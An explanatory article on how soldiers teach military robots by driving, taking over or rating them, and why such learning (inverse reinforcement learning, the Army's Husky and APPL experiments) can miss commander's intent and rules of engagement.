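# Aligning field-taught military robots with commander's intent and rules of engagement

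## Who teaches, who commands and what the law limits

Soldiers can change the behaviour of a field-taught military robot without writing code. They drive the robot, take the controls when it errs, or rate what it does, and software adjusts its later behaviour to fit. Aligning such a robot means getting its behaviour to match two things that mostly come from people other than its teacher. One is the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and how things should stand at the end of it. The other is the rules of engagement, a military authority's directives on when, where and how its forces may use force. Both have to stay within the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of hostilities.

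In a hypothetical example, a sergeant uses a small wheeled robot to carry water and batteries to an observation post two kilometres away. The captain's order is to keep the post supplied without giving away its position. A gravel track leads straight to the post, but the enemy holds a ridge above the track, so the sergeant drives the robot the long way, along a tree line and then close behind the walls of some abandoned farmhouses. After four nights, the robot makes the trip well by itself.

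Two weeks later the enemy has left the ridge and families have moved back into the farmhouses. A soldier at the post is bleeding. The new order is to get blood and dressings to the post as fast as possible and to keep military vehicles away from the houses. The robot sets off along the tree line and stays close to the farmhouse walls.

The robot drives as the sergeant taught it to, so it has not malfunctioned. Her driving was right under the order she had at the time, but the robot never received her reasons for the detour or the order they were based on.

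### How a robot learns from a soldier

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance. Some of a field-taught robot's objectives come from the operator, the person who uses the robot and, in the cases here, often also teaches it.

The most familiar way to teach is by demonstration, where the operator does the task while the robot records. Training a machine from such recordings is called learning from demonstration, or imitation learning. In its most common form, according to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), the recording is a list of pairs, each joining a state to the action the human expert took in that state. For a robot, a state is roughly what it sensed at one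 moment.

An intervention is a moment when a person takes over from the robot, which the software later uses as a training example. Interventions tend to be informative because they happen where the robot is going wrong, and the log can record both what the robot was about to do and what the person did instead. Stretches without an intervention are harder to interpret, because the person may have approved of what the robot was doing or may not have been paying attention.

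Evaluative feedback requires even less of the teacher. The operator rates what the robot is doing without touching the controls, so even a soldier who drives badly can help by recognising bad driving. But a low rating doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, and it usually arrives a second or two late, so the software has to infer which action the operator was rating.

Each way of teaching the robot produces a policy, which is the engineers' term for the rule, often a neural network, that the robot uses to turn what it senses into an action. (This is unrelated to national policy, which comes up below.) There are two basic ways to turn recorded drives into a policy.

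Behaviour cloning fits the policy directly to the teacher's recorded actions. The software feeds the network a recorded camera view, compares the network's steering command with the one the sergeant gave, adjusts the network to shrink the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. The policy can therefore also copy habits that made sense only in the teacher's circumstances. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, a vehicle comes to a crossroads and the learner receives only the expert's choice, "turn right", with no figure for how narrowly the expert preferred it to the alternatives. A well-known weakness of cloned policies is that a small steering error can take the robot somewhere the teacher never drove, where it has no example to follow and may err further. Interventions partly remedy this by supplying examples from the places where the robot has drifted.

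Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer a reward function, a numerical score of how good a situation or action is, that would explain the teacher's behaviour. The robot then tries to get as high a score as it can. Similarly, someone who sees a neighbour walk the long way to the station every day for a month might conclude that the neighbour dislikes the hill on the shorter route. That conclusion gives a fair idea of which way the neighbour would walk in another town. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast as one between learning "how" an expert solves a task and learning "why" the expert behaves that way.

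That "why" is narrower than it sounds. From the sergeant's four drives, behaviour cloning might produce a robot that follows this particular wall. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers something closer to a reason, but it can carry the mistake further, because the robot might learn to score walls and trees highly in general and so seek out farmhouses in every valley it enters.

Newer systems also accept instructions in words. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. A robot running such a model could receive a new order as text, but its response would still depend on the examples used to train the model.

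### From the law down to the operator

The sergeant used her own judgement to choose a route, but within limits set, in descending order of authority, by the law of armed conflict, national policy, the rules of engagement, and the order with its statement of intent. *Keystone Joint Operations Module* (2026), Joint Staff J7's course material for senior enlisted leaders in the US forces, reduces a similar hierarchy to three questions: what can I do, what may I do, and what should I do. The first depends on capability, the second on law, policy and orders, and the third on the commander's guidance and intent.

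The law of armed conflict stays the same from mission to mission. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, an essay critical of the current US leadership, calls it an "invariant baseline" for every choice about force. Its principles include distinction, which requires fighters to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military advantage. Commanders and troops must also take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, a training text for soldiers and Marines, says US policy is to comply even when the enemy does not. The law also covers equipment through the weapons review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon could be used lawfully.

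National policy can be stricter than the law. According to Just Security, a government fighting insurgents among civilians may restrict certain munitions or limit how long a unit can hold a suspect. Against a large conventional army, the same government may let troops open fire as soon as they meet a designated enemy, which can also be lawful.

Rules of engagement turn law, policy and the needs of the mission into instructions. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) quotes the definition in the US military's joint publication on legal support, which describes them as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which US forces will start or continue combat with other forces they encounter. An invented example for the observation post might read: "Treat a vehicle as showing hostile intent if it leaves the road, speeds up towards the post and ignores a flare. Mortar fire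 within 500 metres of the village needs the battalion commander's approval." The mortar rule is stricter than the law, which would permit some such fire without the commander's approval. According to a Joint Staff J7 checklist for commanders, nothing in the rules of engagement limits the right and obligation to defend the unit.

US forces begin from standing rules of engagement, whose full text is secret, and commanders adapt them to a region and a mission. A Just Security essay cites Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine subordinate levels at which commanders may amplify the rules. Higher headquarters set them out at length in a classified appendix to the operations order, while the soldier at the front gets a pocket card. According to the essay, nobody justifies or explains the rules at that level. The person most likely to train a robot in the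 field therefore works from the shortest version of the rules and may never have heard the reasons for them.

The order contains the commander's intent. The US Army's 1993 field manual, quoted in Dotterer's *Commander's Intent*, describes intent as "a concise expression of the purpose of the operation" that also gives the desired end state. The manual requires people two levels below the commander to understand it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Australian doctrine that includes the method alongside purpose and end state. As an invented example, the sergeant's captain might write: "We are supplying the post so that battalion can watch the valley without the enemy knowing. At the end of the week the post is manned, stocked and undiscovered."

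A good statement of intent is useful when the plan fails. If a fallen tree blocks the route, the sergeant can work out that a late delivery is better than a visible one, even though the orders don't cover a blocked route. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined*, intent gives leaders "the ability to deviate from a specific plan" and still achieve what the commander ultimately wants. Mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, depends on intent, but commanders do not always write it well. Dotterer describes company commanders in training who issued such lengthy guidance under that heading that the line between the purpose and the plan blurred.

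The law gives operators duties as well as limits in the choices left to them. In *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, a memo from the US Defense Department's top lawyer, Ney (2020) states that service members must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. They should also not read an order as implicitly authorising a violation when another reasonable reading is available. Soldiers who carry out orders are therefore also a check on the chain of command, and a robot does not gain that role by copying their driving habits. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Letendre (2020) argues that applying the laws of war is a job for people, not machines, and that the commander stays legally responsible for how a force employs an autonomous weapon, even as operators move further from its individual decisions.

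The parts of this chain change at different speeds. Treaties last for decades, orders may last a night, and rules of engagement fall somewhere between. The rules can become tighter or looser, as *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) illustrates. In Afghanistan in 2009, General Stanley McChrystal tightened the standards for air-to-ground fire to protect civilians. In March 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told reporters that the country would fight with "no stupid rules of engagement". When the rules change, a soldier gets a new card and a briefing, but a robot that learned under the old rules keeps behaving as it did until somebody retrains it or blocks the behaviour.

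### What the log keeps

One entry in the robot's log from the sergeant's third night might contain a camera frame, a laser scan of the ground ahead, a position, a speed of 1.2 metres per second and a steering command of four degrees to the left. The next entry, a tenth of a second later, would have the same items with slightly different numbers. The log records the operator's actions in great detail, but it has no fields for the operator's reason, the commander's purpose or some legal limits, all of which also shaped the drive.

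The sergeant steered left to stay under the branches, out of sight of the ridge, but the log entry would look the same if she had wanted the firmer ground under the trees or had learned to favor tree lines from her instructors. Inverse reinforcement learning can narrow down these explanations if the drives vary enough, for instance if on one night she had to choose between soft ground with cover and firm ground without it. If cover and firm ground always came together, no method can separate them using those drives alone.

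The sergeant wanted cover because it served the captain's purpose, which was to keep the post hidden. All four drives took place under that order, so concealment mattered on each, and the data contains no evidence that it could ever stop mattering. At best, a learner could accurately infer how the sergeant weighed things while that order stood.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, who study a related problem, warn that imperfect experts put errors into the data and that a learner may copy them, particularly in unusual situations. They describe methods that give less weight to a doubtful teacher. Those methods would do little here because the sergeant was a good teacher, and a filter for quality would keep all her drives.

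Legal limits are the hardest to recover, because obeying one often leaves nothing to record. The sergeant never drove through the schoolyard, but the log doesn't show whether her orders put it off limits or it just wasn't on the way. Some limits also depend on facts that the robot's sensors may not pick up. An empty farmhouse and an inhabited one can look identical to a laser scanner, so a robot that relies on one may be unable to follow a rule about inhabited houses. The Joint Staff checklist includes a question about the human version of this problem, which is whether subordinates have the means to comply with a restriction. Its example is a rule that troops must observe where their indirect fire lands in areas of civilian concentration, which a unit cannot follow if it cannot see the place.

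To make the recordings more informative, the sergeant could explain her choices aloud as she drives, and her unit could attach the current order to every recording. Both seem worth doing, if only because someone could then see that all the tree-line drives belonged to an order about concealment. But people give incomplete accounts of their own habits, and an operator cannot pass on the reasons for a rule if nobody has told her what they are.

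Another approach is to keep the limits out of the teaching. Engineers can write them as rules and enforce them with a runtime constraint, a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and blocks those that break a rule. They often write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "never enter the zone before clearance". This suits limits that somebody thought to write down and that the robot's sensors can check. It suits commander's intent poorly, because much of the value of intent is in guiding action in situations nobody foresaw.

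### What counts as field-taught, and what the evidence covers

Here, a robot is field-taught when its operator's demonstrations, interventions or ratings change what it does after it has left the developer. Taught behaviour is whatever the robot does differently as a result. The operator does not need to be a programmer. The robot may finish learning on board within minutes, or a company may train a new policy on the recordings and send it back weeks later, which leaves more time for someone to inspect it. Remote control alone does not count, because nothing carries over to the next mission. Entering waypoints or choosing a mode from a menu does not count either, because the operator gives an explicit instruction that anyone can read back.

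Most published teaching experiments concern movement, such as which ground to prefer, how fast to go and how to get past an obstacle. There are good reasons to be careful about applying their results to the use of force. A soldier can demonstrate a route many times in an afternoon, and a poor choice of ground usually becomes clear quickly and with little harm, but nobody can safely produce as many real decisions to open fire. Those decisions also rest on terms such as "imminent", whose meaning depends on the facts of each situation. A robot that learns to prefer gravel to mud from a handful of drives is therefore weak evidence that one could learn to recognise hostile intent the same way. Failures are more likely to carry over. If a learner cannot tell from four drives why a sergeant kept to the trees, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a few examples of when she held her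 fire.

A robot's movements can matter legally even when it carries no weapon. A military vehicle beside an inhabited farmhouse may draw fire onto the people inside, and the duty to take feasible precautions applies to planning a supply run as well as planning an attack.

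## A robot learns terrain preferences from a few drives

*Robot Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2018) describes a robot that learned from a few drives to stay close to buildings, much as the sergeant's robot did. Two of the researchers were at the US Army Research Laboratory and one was at Carnegie Mellon University. They taught a Clearpath Husky, a small wheeled research vehicle, to follow the edge of a road and, as a separate behaviour, to move covertly using buildings as cover.

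The researchers wanted soldiers to be able to teach the robot in the field. Rogers told Baker, who interviewed the team for Global Defence Technology, that engineers traditionally had to set a penalty for each type of terrain by hand, which was difficult and hard to extend to new terrain. With the new method, a teammate could adjust the robot's driving with a few demonstrations. Rogers also imagined robots adapted to one operator, or to one unit with an unusual mission.

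Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2022) expanded *Robot navigation from human demonstration* into a journal article, which adds field tests, a third behaviour and a way to correct the robot while it operates.

### The tests with the Husky

For each demonstration, a person drove the robot by remote control from a start point to a goal. For the road-edge behaviour, the robot had to stay on the road but close to the grass, out of the way of larger vehicles. The examples were six drives at a road junction in a wooded area. The team tested the learned behaviour there about two months later, and then at a training site built to resemble a village.

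Before each test run, a person drove the route in the desired way. The researchers then measured how far the robot strayed from that drive by averaging the distance from each point on the robot's path to the nearest point on the human's path. They did the same for a standard planner that avoids obstacles but ignores terrain.

| Behaviour | Teaching drives | Test | Learned planner: average gap | Standard planner: average gap |
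|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge | 6 | Original site | 3.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Road edge | the same 6 | Village, nine routes | 1.1 to 4.2 m | 1.5 to 5.9 m |
| Covert | 4 | Village, one route | 1.4 m | 5.2 m |
| Road edge, avoiding danger zones | 12 | Village, three routes | 0.8 to 1.7 m | 1.0 to 1.7 m |

In the village, the learned planner came closer to the human's path on eight of the nine road-edge routes. The robot left the road on the ninth, and the researchers suspected this was because the road there was narrower and had less grass beside it.

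The team taught and tested the covert behaviour, including the new drives and retraining, in the last few hours of its field session. The journal article reports four teaching drives, while Wigness, Rogers and colleagues (2021) report two in *Using perception cues for context-aware navigation in dynamic outdoor environments*. Both numbers are very small, and the result is good evidence that an operator can teach a recognisable driving habit in an afternoon.

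The result is much weaker evidence that the robot learned to hide. The standard planner had no information about terrain and nothing to make it favor cover, so it was bound to score badly. The human's drive before each trial had also filled in the robot's map, so the robot did not have to find its way over unseen ground. The score measured only how closely the robot followed a human's path, and the researchers did not test whether an observer could see the robot.

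### From a drive to a set of weights

The Husky's software divided the ground into a grid and marked whether each cell contained an obstacle, road or grass, properties that engineers call features. It detected obstacles with the laser scanner and terrain with a camera. The software also made blurred copies of each feature's map, so that a cell near grass counted as partly grassy. The blurring made it possible to learn a preference for driving on the road but near the grass.

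Each feature gets a weight. The cost of a path is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The weights determine what the robot does when two aims conflict. In Route Fifty's *Robots learn by 'following the leader'* (2018), Rogers described a robot that should stay on the road and out of a sniper's view, and said that it "needs to break one of the behaviors". The article reports that people assigned the weights, but according to the published papers the software learned them from the drives.

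The learning method is called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to model how taxi drivers choose routes. It rests on the assumption that people usually, but not always, take the cheaper path. The probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost:

P(path) = e^(−cost) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7, and two paths with the same cost are equally likely.

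In an invented example, the sergeant has two ways to reach the post. The road is 400 metres long and the enemy on the ridge can see all of it. The covered route is 600 metres long, with 100 metres exposed. If *a* is the cost of every hundred metres travelled and *b* is the extra cost of every hundred metres exposed, then:

- the road costs 4*a* + 4*b*
- the covered route costs 6*a* + *b*

She takes the covered route. If she was choosing the route with the lower total, then 6*a* + *b* is less than 4*a* + 4*b*, so all we learn about *a* and *b* is that *b* is more than two thirds of *a*.

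The software still has to choose particular weights. Suppose it starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The covered route then costs 7 and the road costs 8, so the model gives her choice a probability of 0.73. Raising *b* to 2 changes the costs to 8 and 12, and the probability rises to 0.98.

The software adjusts the weights by comparing the model's predicted feature totals with those from her real trip. With both weights at 1, the model predicts that she would take the road 27% of the time, which gives an average of 181 metres of exposure per trip. Her real trip had 100, so the software raises *b*. The model also predicts an average length of 546 metres, but she drove 600, so the software lowers *a*. If it changes each weight by half the gap (in hundreds of metres), *a* falls to about 0.73, *b* rises to about 1.40, and the probability of the covered route rises from 73% to 94%. The software repeats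 this until the predicted totals match the demonstrated ones.

Many sets of probabilities could produce the same totals. The method picks the set with the greatest entropy (roughly, the one that spreads probability most evenly over the paths), so it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the totals. This is partly why it can work with few examples.

In the two-route example the totals never match exactly, because the model always gives the road a small probability. If training continued, the software would keep raising *b* and lowering *a* until it treated extra distance as a benefit. This is less likely on real maps, which offer many more paths, and engineers can penalise large weights or stop training early. But when the drives don't fully determine the weights, the results depend partly on the starting weights and on when training stopped. For the first three behaviours, Wigness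 and colleagues started from random weights between −5 and 5.

The method predicts people's choices well when it has plenty of data. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips left out of the training data, the route the software rated most likely matched the driver's for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

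They also point out that once the totals match, the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights were. This is reassuring if the robot repeats the same trip in the same conditions, but much less so if it moves to another valley.

### One drive fits many reasons

Suppose that in the next valley the road is again 400 metres long and fully exposed, but the covered route is 800 metres long, with 100 metres exposed. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the road costs 8 and the covered route 9, so the robot takes the road. With *b* = 2, the road costs 12 and the covered route 10, so the robot takes the covered route. Both sets of weights fit the sergeant's first drive.

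The software in that example started with the correct assumption that exposure was what mattered. Suppose the exposed stretches of both routes are also sunlit and muddy. The sergeant might have wanted concealment, shade to keep the batteries cool, or firm ground. If *c* is the cost of sun and *d* the cost of mud, the road costs 4*a* + 4(*b* + *c* + *d*) and the covered route costs 6*a* + (*b* + *c* + *d*). Her choice shows that *b* + *c* + *d* is more than two thirds of *a*, but not how much each of the three contributes.

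A robot that puts all the weight on avoiding sun would make the same trip she did, and so would one that puts it all on avoiding mud. They behave differently when conditions change. At night no stretch is sunlit, so the robot that learned to avoid sun takes the shorter road in full view of an enemy with night-vision equipment. After a hard frost, the robot that learned to avoid mud does the same. If the software starts with equal weights on all three features, it will leave them equal, because each path it compares has the same total for all three.

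### When the reason is not on the list

A more basic problem with the Husky's covert behaviour was that none of the software's inputs recorded what an enemy could see. It learned the behaviour from maps of obstacles, road and grass, blurred copies of those maps, and a constant term. Even if the driver was thinking about lines of sight, the software could learn only a preference for being near solid objects and away from certain terrain. That preference would not lead the robot to choose the side of a wall facing away from the enemy over the side facing towards it.

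Wigness and colleagues write in their 2021 paper that the behaviour is "certainly not an accurate representation of covert tactics" and serves as a stand-in.

A teacher may care about something that the robot's features leave out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes two outcomes: the software explains the demonstration through a correlated feature that it does have, or it ends up with low confidence in every explanation. Low confidence is better for a military robot, since it could prompt someone to ask the operator what she meant. If the software relies on a correlated feature, the robot can seem to have learned correctly until the correlation no longer holds. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that a robot without the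 feature it needs may learn "a completely different and undesired behavior".

Engineers can add features when they know which ones are missing. In *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers* (Brady, 2018), Wigness said the system could take in prior intelligence, including areas that adversaries could probably see. The journal article similarly uses danger zones, circles two to three metres in radius that represent possible explosive devices.

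In one live test, the robot needed demonstrations as well as a map to learn to avoid danger zones. The operator started with an untrained robot and drove it along the road edge three times, but it still drove onto the grass. A fourth drive corrected this. The team then supplied a map of danger zones, and the robot planned a path straight through one because none of the four drives had involved a danger zone. The operator took over and drove around the zones twice, after which the robot planned paths that avoided them.

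So the software needs a feature that represents the operator's reason and some drives in which that feature made a difference. This is manageable for danger zones, and a written rule could have kept the robot out of the circles without extra drives. It is harder to see what feature would represent a captain's wish to keep the post secret only until the end of the week.

### What more varied drives can settle

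More drives can narrow down the explanations that one drive leaves open. If the sergeant also drives in the second valley and takes the 800-metre covered route, then *b* must be more than four thirds of *a*. If she takes the road there, *b* lies between two thirds and four thirds of *a*. A night drive helps to separate exposure from sun as explanations for her choice, and a drive after a frost helps to separate exposure from mud. Someone who knows which explanations remain can choose the next drive to tell them apart.

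Good theory supports this reply. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish harmless ambiguity about rewards from harmful ambiguity. Some ambiguity is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Ambiguity is harmful when two really different rewards both fit what the person did. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to choose the environments can remove the harmful kind with a small number of them. Their example is asking a vehicle's operator to drive through several terrains. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing behaviour in two suitably different environments is typically enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant.

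The variety of the drives matters more than their number. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that even infinite data from a given source is typically consistent with several reward functions. The software would learn very little about the sergeant's reasons from a hundred more nights on the same route in the same weather.

But these proofs assume better conditions than the field offers. The strongest results assume that the learner can observe what a person would do in every situation, and Amin and Singh acknowledge that in many settings it would see only particular trips. Four drives are a small sample of what the sergeant would do. The proofs also assume that she considers the right features and wants the same thing throughout.

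That last assumption fails when the driver's orders change between drives. Suppose she makes four trips under an order to stay hidden and takes the covered route, then four under an order to hurry and takes the road. If nobody labels the drives, the software treats them as coming from a driver who picks each route half the time. The totals match only when both routes have the same cost, that is, when *b* is exactly two thirds of *a*. The resulting robot has no preference between the routes, which suits neither order. The extra variety made the robot worse because the purpose of the drives varied too.

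*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that no number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward when the situation includes exogenous variables, which are things the experts' actions do not affect, such as the weather. Part of this missing information is harmless, because a robot that can't change the weather does not need to learn how much its teacher disliked rain. The paper also describes cases in which an incompletely identified reward is still good enough for a new environment.

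Recent work tries to fill the gaps in demonstrations with language. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks targeted questions about features the teacher ignored while demonstrating, because the drives carry no information about those features' weights. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer from an instruction which features are relevant, and trains the reward to disregard the others. A sergeant who could tell the robot "stay out of sight of the ridge" would rule out sun and mud at once, if the robot could measure which ground is visible from the ridge.

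### Who decides when to hide

The Army researchers handled changing purposes by keeping a separate set of weights for each behaviour, so the system needs a way to choose between them. In the 2021 system described by Wigness and colleagues, the Husky normally followed the road edge. When it detected pedestrians nearby, it switched to a third behaviour, learned from data on how people walk among other people. When its camera detected a rifle, it switched to the covert weights and kept them until it reached its goal.

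In 11 of 12 trials in a mock village, the robot reached the goal and changed its behaviour when conditions changed. In one trial, a false rifle detection made it change behaviour too early. Its first correct detections came when the rifle was between 0.5 and 9.9 metres away, which is very late to start hiding.

This robot learned how to move along walls from the operators' drives, but engineers wrote the rule for when it should do so. The rule treated any detected rifle as a threat, no matter who was carrying it. A captain who wanted the robot to stay hidden from the start, or to ignore friendly troops with rifles, would have needed someone to change the software.

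Much of the later research has aimed to improve driving over rough ground. *Improving Autonomous Robotic Navigation Using Imitation Learning* (2021) argued that approaches like the 2018 one may take substantial resources to train, and combined imitation with conventional planning. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) extended the approach to costs that account for risk. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) works on a far larger scale, with training data that pairs overhead data on about 1,244 square kilometres of terrain with 1,130 kilometres of GPS tracks from driven vehicles. In tests on a Clearpath Warthog, a larger relative of the Husky, the length of the planner's routes was within 5.5% of the distance a human drove.

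That system treats the tracks as examples of good routes and the ground without tracks as unlabelled, which is sensible because a driver may have had no reason to go there. A robot should learn much more about where vehicles can go from this system than from six drives. But GPS tracks, like the sergeant's log, don't record the driver's reasons, so a unit that needs its robot to stay out of sight would still have to teach or tell it to.

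## Tuning a navigation system through driving, takeovers and ratings

Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL), a project of the University of Texas at Austin and the Army Research Laboratory, changes much less of the robot than the Husky's training did. It keeps the existing navigation software and lets a person who doesn't understand that software adjust its settings by driving the robot, taking over from it or rating its performance.

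Most of the experiments used a common planner based on the dynamic window approach. The planner repeatedly generates possible combinations of speed and turn, predicts where each would take the robot, and picks the one with the best score. The score combines distance from obstacles, closeness to the planned route and progress towards the goal. Engineers choose the settings, such as the maximum speed, the number of options to compare and how much each part of the score counts. Another setting is the inflation radius, which *APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes as the "physical safety margin" around obstacles.

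Settings that work in an open yard can leave the robot stuck in a corridor, and finding better ones normally takes an expert. As with the Husky, the Army hoped soldiers could find them instead. In the U.S. Army's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020), Army researcher Garrett Warnell said soldiers at existing training facilities could contribute "simply by operating their vehicles as normal".

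### Learning settings from one drive

The researchers tested APPLD, the demonstration version of APPL, on a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, in a maze with curved walls, a field of obstacles, a narrow corridor and an open area. One of the researchers, who had played video games but did not know how the planner worked, drove the robot through the maze with an Xbox controller in 52 seconds.

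The software first split the drive into contexts, stretches where one set of settings should be enough. It placed a boundary wherever the pattern of laser readings and driving commands changed. It found three such changes, which gave four contexts that matched the four parts of the maze.

Next, it fitted settings to each context. It fed the recorded sensor data back into the planner, tried many combinations of eight settings, and kept the combination whose commands came closest to the driver's. In symbols, it looked for the settings θ with the smallest

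error(θ) = Σ ‖a − G_θ(x)‖²

Here x is what the planner received at one recorded moment, a is the driver's command at that moment, and G_θ(x) is the command the planner would have given with settings θ. Suppose the driver crossed the open area at 1.5 metres per second. A planner with a maximum speed of 0.5 adds at least 1.0 to the error at every such moment. If the maximum rises to 1.6, the planner can match the driver and the error almost disappears. In the experiment, the search raised the maximum speed from 0.50 to 1.59 metres per second in the open area and lowered it to 0.25 in the corridor. It took about eight hours on a laptop.

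This is behaviour cloning, but it produces eight numbers for each context instead of a new driving policy.

Finally, the software trained a small neural network to recognise the current context from the laser readings. As the robot drives, the network predicts the context at each moment, and the planner switches to the settings for the most common prediction over a short recent period.

The taught robot completed the maze in all ten runs and took 43 seconds on average, nine seconds less than its teacher. With the manufacturer's default settings, the robot failed in the corridor in eight of ten runs, because it got stuck and then hit something while trying to free itself. A robot with a single set of settings fitted to the whole drive failed in at least nine of ten runs in three of the four parts of the maze, so switching between contexts was essential.

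They repeated the method on a second robot, with a different planner, in a university hallway. The software found only one context in a 17-second drive. The software's settings matched the driver's commands more closely than the settings a group of roboticists had spent several days finding.

The Jackal also moved more smoothly than its teacher. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the driver sometimes stopped and started or overshot, and a well-tuned planner smooths out such mistakes. Faster, smoother driving is an improvement if the aim is to get through a maze quickly. But if a sergeant drives slowly past a farmhouse to keep the noise down, a robot that makes the same trip faster fails to carry out part of her intent.

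### Teaching only where the robot fails

Much of a full drive covers ground the robot already handles well, so Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, asked the teacher to step in only at the trouble spots. They distinguished between required takeovers, when the robot is stuck or about to crash, and optional ones, when it is merely slow or clumsy.

One of the researchers followed a Jackal robot around an obstacle course and took over four times, twice for each reason. Each time, the researcher stopped the robot, drove it back to where the trouble had started, and drove that stretch properly. The software treated each takeover as a separate context and fitted settings to it as before. These takeovers changed only the planner's settings, whereas Scout AI's Fury system learns a whole driving policy from takeovers.

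The takeover version also falls back on the planner's default settings when its context network's confidence is below 0.8, because settings learned in one tight corner can work badly elsewhere. In *APPL*, an overview of the whole project, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) report tests on 300 simulated courses. A robot that had learned from only the two necessary takeovers and had no fallback took 31% longer than the default planner. With all four takeovers and the fallback, the robot was significantly faster than the default planner on 44% of the courses and significantly slower on 3%.

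On the physical courses, four takeovers worked slightly better than a full demonstration. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the driver was more cautious than the default planner where the planner was doing fine, and the software copied that caution.

### Ratings, from bowling to driving

Some soldiers may not want to risk a crash by taking the controls. Conant (2018), in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*, argues for ratings by comparing raters to basketball fans, who can judge a three-point shot even if they can't make one.

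*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on the Atari game Bowling before APPL existed. A person watched a program play and signalled approval or disapproval. A neural network learned to predict how the person would rate a possible action, given the last two screen images. The program then took the action with the highest predicted rating.

To allow for the delay in people's ratings, Deep TAMER applied each one to everything the program had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. If the trainer signalled approval ten seconds into a game, the rating counted towards actions from second 6 to second 9.8. For each of these actions, training reduced the quantity

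w × (predicted rating − actual rating)²

where w is the estimated probability that the person meant that action. To speed up learning, the researchers trained part of the network in advance to compress the screen images into 100 numbers. The software also stored each rating and learned from it repeatedly.

Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play a game, and six of the programs played better than their trainers. The programs' average score passed the trainers' average after seven minutes and an expert player's score after 15. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms of the time, which learn by trial and error from the game score, learned nothing useful in the same time.

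Bowling suits this method because the result of a throw is visible within seconds, and the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell before rating it. But a sergeant may never find out whether the enemy saw her robot, so she could only rate whether the route looked hidden to her.

*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) used ratings to tune the Jackal's navigation. A researcher followed the robot for about 30 minutes and pressed a button whenever it drove badly. The software recorded a rating twice a second and counted it as approval if the researcher hadn't pressed the button. A network predicted the rating for each available set of planner settings, and the robot used the set with the highest prediction.

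The table gives average times in seconds for the takeover and rating experiments, with five runs for each figure.

| Course | Default settings | Full drive | Takeovers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover experiment, teaching course | 134.0 | 78.0 | 70.6 | not tested |
| Takeover experiment, new course | 109.2 | 62.0 | 59.0 | not tested |
| Rating experiment, teaching course | 143.1 | not tested | 79.8 | 75.2 |
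| Rating experiment, new course | 150.5 | not tested | 86.4 | 83.9 |

Ratings did about as well as takeovers. Xiao and colleagues say the small advantage for ratings is not statistically significant. But the robot learning from ratings was choosing among five sets of settings, four of which came from earlier takeovers. The person pressing the button taught it only when to use each set. Wang and colleagues found that without reasonably good settings to start from, the method typically couldn't learn.

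In simulation, a formula replaced the human rater and gave higher ratings the faster the robot moved towards its goal. This encouraged the robot to drive fast even when approaching a narrow exit, where, the researchers point out, a person would expect it to slow down.

### What a drive, a takeover and a rating reveal

A drive shows what the operator preferred to do but not why, as with the sergeant's tree line. In the takeover experiment, the researchers treated the driver's caution as a flaw because they wanted the robot to be fast, but a unit trying not to wake a village would have wanted the robot to keep that caution.

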